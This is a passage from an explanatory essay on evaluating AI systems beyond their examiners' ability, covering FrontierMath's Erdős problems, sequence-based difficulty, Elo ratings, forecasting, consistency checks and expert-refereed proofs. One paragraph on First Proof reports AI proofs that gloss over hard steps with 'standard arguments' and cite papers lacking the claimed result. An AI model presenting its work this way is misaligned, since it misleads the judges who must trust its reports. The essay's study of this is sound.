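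Epoch AI applies this idea in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a separate project from the FrontierMath tiers whose answer key it had to correct. Mathematicians propose questions that serious attempts have failed to answer, and each question comes with its own checking program, called a verifier. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, some verifiers accept strong evidence short of proof. For example, mathematicians believe that nobody can factor certain large integers quickly without a general breakthrough. A program can confirm that a system quickly factored several of them, but not that its method always works.

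Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that the first problem an AI system solved was a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and couldn't settle then or in several later attempts. So the system received credit for solving a problem that the person who set it had failed to solve.

A verified solution doesn't show who found it. In August 2026 Epoch AI listed a problem about the symmetry group M₂₃ as solved by humans, because one of the solvers said nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. It provisionally credited AI with the 668-row Hadamard matrix, which came from three people working with Anthropic's Claude. In September it added a "human + AI" label for cases where people steered the system but probably couldn't have succeeded without it, according to the change log in *FrontierMath* (2026). Epoch's own runs avoid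 this ambiguity because nobody helps the model, which gets four attempts at every problem with a fixed budget.

Failure on these problems is much harder to interpret. A verifier can confirm that a grid or a polynomial has the required property, but it can't confirm that none exists. Epoch estimates that between 10% and 40% of its problems have no solution that a verifier could accept. For one problem, Epoch lost confidence that any counterexample was small enough for the program to check, and it removed two others because their verifiers might have rejected correct solutions. A model may therefore fail because a problem is hard, because it is impossible, or because its verifier is faulty. Epoch doesn't publish percentage scores for this set.

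### Erdős problems and formal proofs

Most open questions in mathematics ask for a proof of a general statement, so there is no grid or number to check. A proof assistant can check the proof itself. Lean, for example, is a programming language for mathematical proofs whose core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses Lean to test models on 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones he thought most interesting and difficult among the 652 still open in August 2026. He included only problems whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

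A model can either prove or disprove a conjecture, so a false conjecture can still be used as a test question. A checking program compiles each submission in an isolated environment and accepts it only if it proves exactly the statement Epoch wrote, uses no extra assumptions and passes the kernel's check. Five models each had one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time.

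A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. Epoch gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, and Astra settled five across all its attempts.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
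| 74 | Infinite graphs that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Primes that divide the sums of pairs of numbers | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | How many edges force a graph to contain every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How fast the number of edges can grow in graphs that avoid a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, which has 16 subsets. The goal is to find how small the largest number N can be in such a set of n numbers. The 2ⁿ different sums all lie between 0 and n × N, so N must be at least roughly 2ⁿ/n. Powers of two give an N of half of 2ⁿ, and mathematicians had brought this down to about 0.22 of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that N could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this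 by showing that N can fall below any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ if n is large enough.

If Erdős had written this conjecture as a true-or-false question for an expert-written test, the key would have been "true", and a system that found the counterexample would have lost the point. In Problem 74, Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a certain kind of graph existed, and Astra proved that it doesn't if the conditions are strict enough. In both cases the system contradicted the people who posed the question, and the checking program gave it credit without anyone having to review a disputed answer, which GPQA and HLE can't do.

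Such a success shows less about whether a new model is better than an old one. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved another Erdős conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* objected that the result needed a control, since a mathematician had got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce it. That control was imperfect too, because someone who already knows the answer may steer a model towards it. The objection is still sound, since a company that tries hundreds of problems and announces one success hasn't shown how often its model succeeds.

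Epoch's fixed list and budget answer most of that objection, but the scores alone are weak evidence. If Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally good, and equally likely to solve a problem the other missed, Astra would be the solver of two such problems a quarter of the time. The repeated attempts are stronger evidence. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, each time for less than $300, while every other model failed both. A model as good as Astra would be very unlikely to miss them.

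The 66 failures are harder to interpret. A model may find a proof but be unable to write it in Lean within the budget. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the natural-language disproof of the distance conjecture was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the original could cite. In principle, a conjecture may also be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms.

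Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. So at least 15 of the 66 that Astra failed in the benchmark run were solved within about two months. Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released in October. Across all its runs, Astra made two to five attempts at each of 56 problems that it never solved, 172 attempts in total. These repeated failures are better evidence that those problems were too hard, but only for Astra with those budgets.

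Once a proof is public, a later model may have seen it in training, so Epoch plans to leave out problems solved before a model's training data ends. The latest training cutoff among the models it had tested by October was June 2026, so contamination wasn't yet a concern. But the set will shrink as problems are solved, leaving those that both people and models have failed to solve.

That filter resembles the one that filled HLE with wrong answers. These problems have no answer key, so it can't select for wrong answers here, but it could still select for badly stated problems. In a report on ten other results that OpenAI announced with Lean proofs, SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original question. For the Erdős set, 50 of the statements came from an existing Google DeepMind library and AI wrote the other 18. Bloom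 reviewed those 18, but Epoch warns that errors may remain. A misstatement that makes a conjecture trivially false will probably be found, because a model will refute it easily and a mathematician will read the refutation, but one that makes a conjecture harder could go unnoticed.

### Building questions harder than the examiner

Open problems are scarce, and nobody knows how difficult they are until somebody solves them. Hernández-Orallo tries to create difficult questions on demand that a weak examiner can use to test a stronger system. He chooses a rule, uses it to generate a sequence, and asks the system to continue the sequence without seeing the rule. In one example, the rule is to go clockwise round the Mediterranean, and the terms are Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Montenegro. The next term is Albania. A small language model that knows the rule can confirm this,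 even if it could never have found a complicated rule from the terms alone.

A sequence may fit several rules. The letters a, b, b, c, c could come from writing the first letter once, the second twice and the third three times, which would make the next letter c. They could also come from writing a once and every later letter twice, which would make it d. Hernández-Orallo rejects an item if another rule of about the same complexity gives a different continuation. Showing more terms eventually eliminates the competing rules.

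He measures difficulty in bits:

difficulty = cost of the rule + log₂(number of tokens needed to apply it)

A rule's size in bits depends on how predictable its wording is to a reference language model that has seen the sequence. A word with a probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits. If a rule is 40 bits and applying it takes 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), the difficulty is 40 + log₂ 1,024 = 50 bits. A search that tries smaller rules first would need up to about 2⁵⁰ steps to find it, and each further bit doubles the search. The scale has no upper limit, so in theory it never saturates.

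Hernández-Orallo gave a first set of these questions to twelve models. Generally, the harder a question was by this measure, the fewer models solved it (rank correlation −0.79). The hardest certified questions were about 190 bits beyond the ability of the strongest model.

The weak examiner causes two problems, however. Finding the simplest rule for a sequence is intractable, so the method uses a medium-sized model to search for simpler rules and gets only an upper limit on the difficulty. A stronger system may find a simpler rule that the search missed, which makes the question easier than its label indicates. If that rule also leads to a different next term, the system will lose the point for what is arguably the better answer. The second problem is that every model fails the hardest questions, so a question with a missed rival rule looks the same as a sound one. The correlation comes from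 questions that some models can solve, so it can't confirm the labels above that level.

### Scores without a maximum

On some tasks, a better system can improve on the author's own solution. Epoch AI's newsletter recommends optimisation tasks for this reason. AlgoTune measures how much a system can speed up numerical programs, ALE-bench how well it can write programs that solve problems with many constraints, and PostTrainBench how effectively it can improve another model by further training. If the author's program takes ten seconds and a system writes one that gives the same results in two, the author can measure the improvement by timing both programs, without understanding how the faster one works.

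The size of a gain is harder to interpret than its direction. The first halving of a program's running time may take an afternoon, while the second may require a new algorithm. Some tasks also have an unknown limit, so scores may flatten because the solutions are almost as good as possible. Epoch AI faces the first difficulty with open problems that ask for an improvement on a mathematical record. Once a system beats the record, Epoch marks the problem as solved and doesn't officially count further improvements, because fewer people have worked on the new record and it is harder to tell what beating it would mean.

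Another option is to make the same kind of task larger. On Epoch AI's podcast, Tom Adamczewski describes MirrorCode, in which a system must rewrite an existing program without seeing its source code. The system gets the documentation and a working copy it can run on any input. The original program supplies the correct output, so nobody has to write an answer key. In principle, the tasks can range from a ten-line utility to some of the largest software projects ever built.

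When Adamczewski spoke, the hardest task that AI systems could definitely complete was a text-formatting program of about 16,000 lines. He guessed that it would take an experienced engineer several weeks, but nobody had measured this. The systems had not managed programs of about 100,000 lines. He had expected the test to be very hard, but models had already saturated many of its early tasks. The test also covers only work that someone can specify exactly, which excludes most of what software engineers find difficult about their jobs.

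Games provide ratings without a maximum. In the Elo system, which chess players use, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score, counting a draw as half a win, of

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The Elo rating formula is the item response formula in other units, with the opponent in place of the question. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, 400 points gives 91% and 800 gives 99%. Suppose one program is 400 points better than the best human, and a second program is 400 points better than the first. The human would score about 1% against the second program, which is too low to measure that program's strength. But games between the two programs measure the gap between them, and the rules determine the winner, so no human has to understand the moves.

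The two gaps add up only if strength lies on a single scale. A program could beat the first opponent through a quirk in its style and do much worse against others. A rating also covers just one game, and it measures strength relative to the other players, so it can rise because they got weaker. When people apply the same formula to votes on which of two written answers is better, voters decide the winner instead of rules, so a quality they don't notice can't raise the rating.

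### Answers that arrive later

A test author can ask whether a bill will become law by June without knowing the answer, because the outcome will be known by then. A model cannot have memorised the outcome if the question concerns events after its training, provided the evaluator keeps later news away from it.

Forecasters usually give a probability, and the Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose each of many events has a 60% chance of happening. A forecaster who always says 60% will average 0.24, and one who always says 50% will average 0.25. The better forecaster's lead on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.1, ten times the average lead of 0.01. It would take about 380 independent questions for the average lead to reach two standard errors.

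No forecaster can do better than 0.24 on average in this example, however much they know. The limit depends on how predictable the events are, and nobody knows what it is for real events. If the best scores on a forecasting test stop improving, the models may have stopped improving or they may have reached the limit. The author's limits also affect how the questions are worded. For example, a bill may pass with half its text removed, and someone must then decide whether that counts as passing.

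Withheld experimental results work in much the same way. A chemist can run a hundred reactions, keep the yields private and ask a system to predict them. The chemist doesn't need to be able to predict the yields, whereas some questions have answers that an author must reason out and may get wrong. But measurements have errors too. If the yields are accurate to about five percentage points, a system that predicts every true yield exactly will still typically differ from the recorded ones by that much. Repeating each reaction four times and averaging would halve the error, at four times the cost. When a system disagrees with one recorded yield, the record may be wrong, perhaps because a flask was contaminated, and only repeating the experiment will show whether it is.

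### Contradictions as evidence of error

Evaluators can find some mistakes without knowing the correct answer. Suppose a system gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and, when asked separately, a 45% chance of no rain. These probabilities should add up to 100% but add up to 115%, so at least one is off by at least 7.5 points, whether or not it rains.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested whether models were consistent in evaluating chess positions, making forecasts and making legal decisions, where correct answers are hard or impossible to get. They found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast that a sports record would get worse and then improve again. A model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to his or her criminal record.

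The chess result shows that people can detect errors in a system that surpasses them. A strong engine evaluates positions better than any human, so a grandmaster who disagrees with it is probably wrong. But when the engine gives conflicting evaluations of equivalent positions, anyone who sees that the positions are equivalent can prove that it has erred, even without knowing which evaluation is wrong.

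A system can also be consistent but useless. For example, one that gives every event a 50% chance will always pass the rain check. A contradiction therefore proves an error, but the absence of contradictions proves little. With the Erdős problems, by contrast, a success proves much more than a failure. The consistency rules also come from people and can have exceptions. For example, athletics authorities sometimes annul a record, which makes the official best worse.

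### Easy questions asked many times

A test can also leave room for scores to rise by asking questions whose answers are beyond doubt and demanding that the system never fail. *Humanity's First Exam*, published by Google researchers in November 2026 (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), takes this approach with 544 elementary prompts in 136 families of four closely related ones. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them.

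The top five of the 18 models they tested answered between 96% and 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. The five were further apart on the stricter measure, which requires a model to succeed consistently across a whole family. On that measure they averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, though all five solved at least something in every family.

If each model answered each prompt once, missing 4% of the prompts could make it fail at most 16% of the families, so no score could be below 84%. The lowest was 80.5%, so the measure must also count repeated attempts. If it requires four correct attempts at each of the four prompts, a model that got a random 3% of its answers wrong would pass only about 61% of the families. The actual average is far higher, so most of the errors probably come from a few prompts that a model fails repeatedly. According to Kelly and colleagues,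 73% of the wrong answers involve visual perception, where giving a model more time to reason helps much less than it does with text and symbols.

This scoring also magnifies mistakes in the answer key, because one wrong answer fails a whole family of four prompts. The best model, at 92.4%, failed about ten families, and ten faulty prompts, one in each family and less than 2% of the test, would be enough to explain that. Faulty prompts are a real risk because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models failed it in four attempts, and such a filter favours prompts with wrong answers in the key. But nearly anyone can do tasks like counting mugs, so checking the disputed prompts would take an afternoon, whereas checking HLE's took months of specialist work.

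### Experts as judges of whole pieces of work

When no program, event or rule can settle whether an answer is right, an expert can read the work and judge it. This helps with systems that outdo their examiners only if judges can recognise work better than their own, as people often can. A radiologist who missed a hairline fracture will usually see it once somebody points to it, and mathematicians can follow proofs they would never have found. A recommendation whose benefits would take years to appear is much harder to judge.

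Tests that ask for proofs are the best suited to registering performance beyond their authors, because a judge can give full marks to a valid proof by a route that the problem's author never considered, whereas an unexpected answer can't get full marks under an answer key. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI systems' solutions by the same criteria as the students', according to Epoch AI's newsletter.

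First Proof, a project run by four mathematicians, extends this to research. Contributors supply problems from their own work that they have solved but whose proofs they have never published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the second round, in which four AI systems were run on ten such problems. Two or three of the 30 expert referees read each of the 39 resulting proofs without knowing which system had written it. For seven of the ten problems, the organisers rated at least one proof as essentially flawless or needing only minor revisions.

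One system solved a problem about random processes with a proof that differed from the contributor's and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on another problem, in metric geometry. The organisers had earlier tried the problems on several leading models, none of which solved them, so they too had filtered against models. But an independent expert had checked each contributor's proof before the test, and the referees judged the argument itself, so a correct system would not automatically have lost credit because of a contributor's mistake.

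The referees also noticed that the AI proofs tended to be very detailed on routine steps and brief on the hardest ones. Some justified a crucial step only by "standard arguments", and some cited papers that didn't contain the result. Such proofs are most likely to deceive a judge who is weaker than the system, because a judge who could not have done the hard step will have trouble seeing that it is missing.

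Even the experts often disagreed. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the 39 proofs to test automatic checkers. It excluded one system's proofs, which contained many errors, and kept only the 16 of the remaining 29 or 30 on which the referees agreed. Of these, 13 were flawed and 3 were correct. Some disagreements may have been about how much repair a proof needed, but a test whose judges agree on little more than half of the answers can't separate systems that perform similarly.

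In October 2026 First Proof (2026) announced the results of its third round. ProofCouncil, an academic system that calls GPT-6 Astra many times, solved nine of ten problems, and Astra alone solved seven. The organisers present each result as a gain of two problems over the second round, comparing Astra with the earlier OpenAI model. The comparison is doubtful because the problems and the marking both changed, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, advises against combining the two rounds.

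After one change, a wrong proof could lose points, while a blank answer scored zero. If a wrong proof lost as many points as a correct one earned, a system would do best to submit only when it was more than 50% sure. The penalty protects the referees' time, the scarcest part of the test. Thirty experts met for two days to mark the work of five systems, and organisers have to repeat that effort for every new system.

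Medicine is a harder case because an answer to a patient can't be verified from the answer alone. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health. Physicians wrote the marking criteria for each, such as points for advising an urgent visit to hospital, and a language model applies them to a system's reply. OpenAI also asked physicians to write their own replies, and gave some of them models' answers to work from. These physicians improved on answers from 2024 models, but on average they couldn't improve on answers from April 2025 models.

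That doesn't show that the later answers couldn't be better. The physicians may no longer have been able to see the flaws in them, or may have made improvements that the criteria didn't reward. An answer that mentions a dangerous interaction between two medicines gets no points for it if no physician thought to list it. If every physician who wrote criteria for that conversation shares an outdated belief, an answer that correctly contradicts it loses points.
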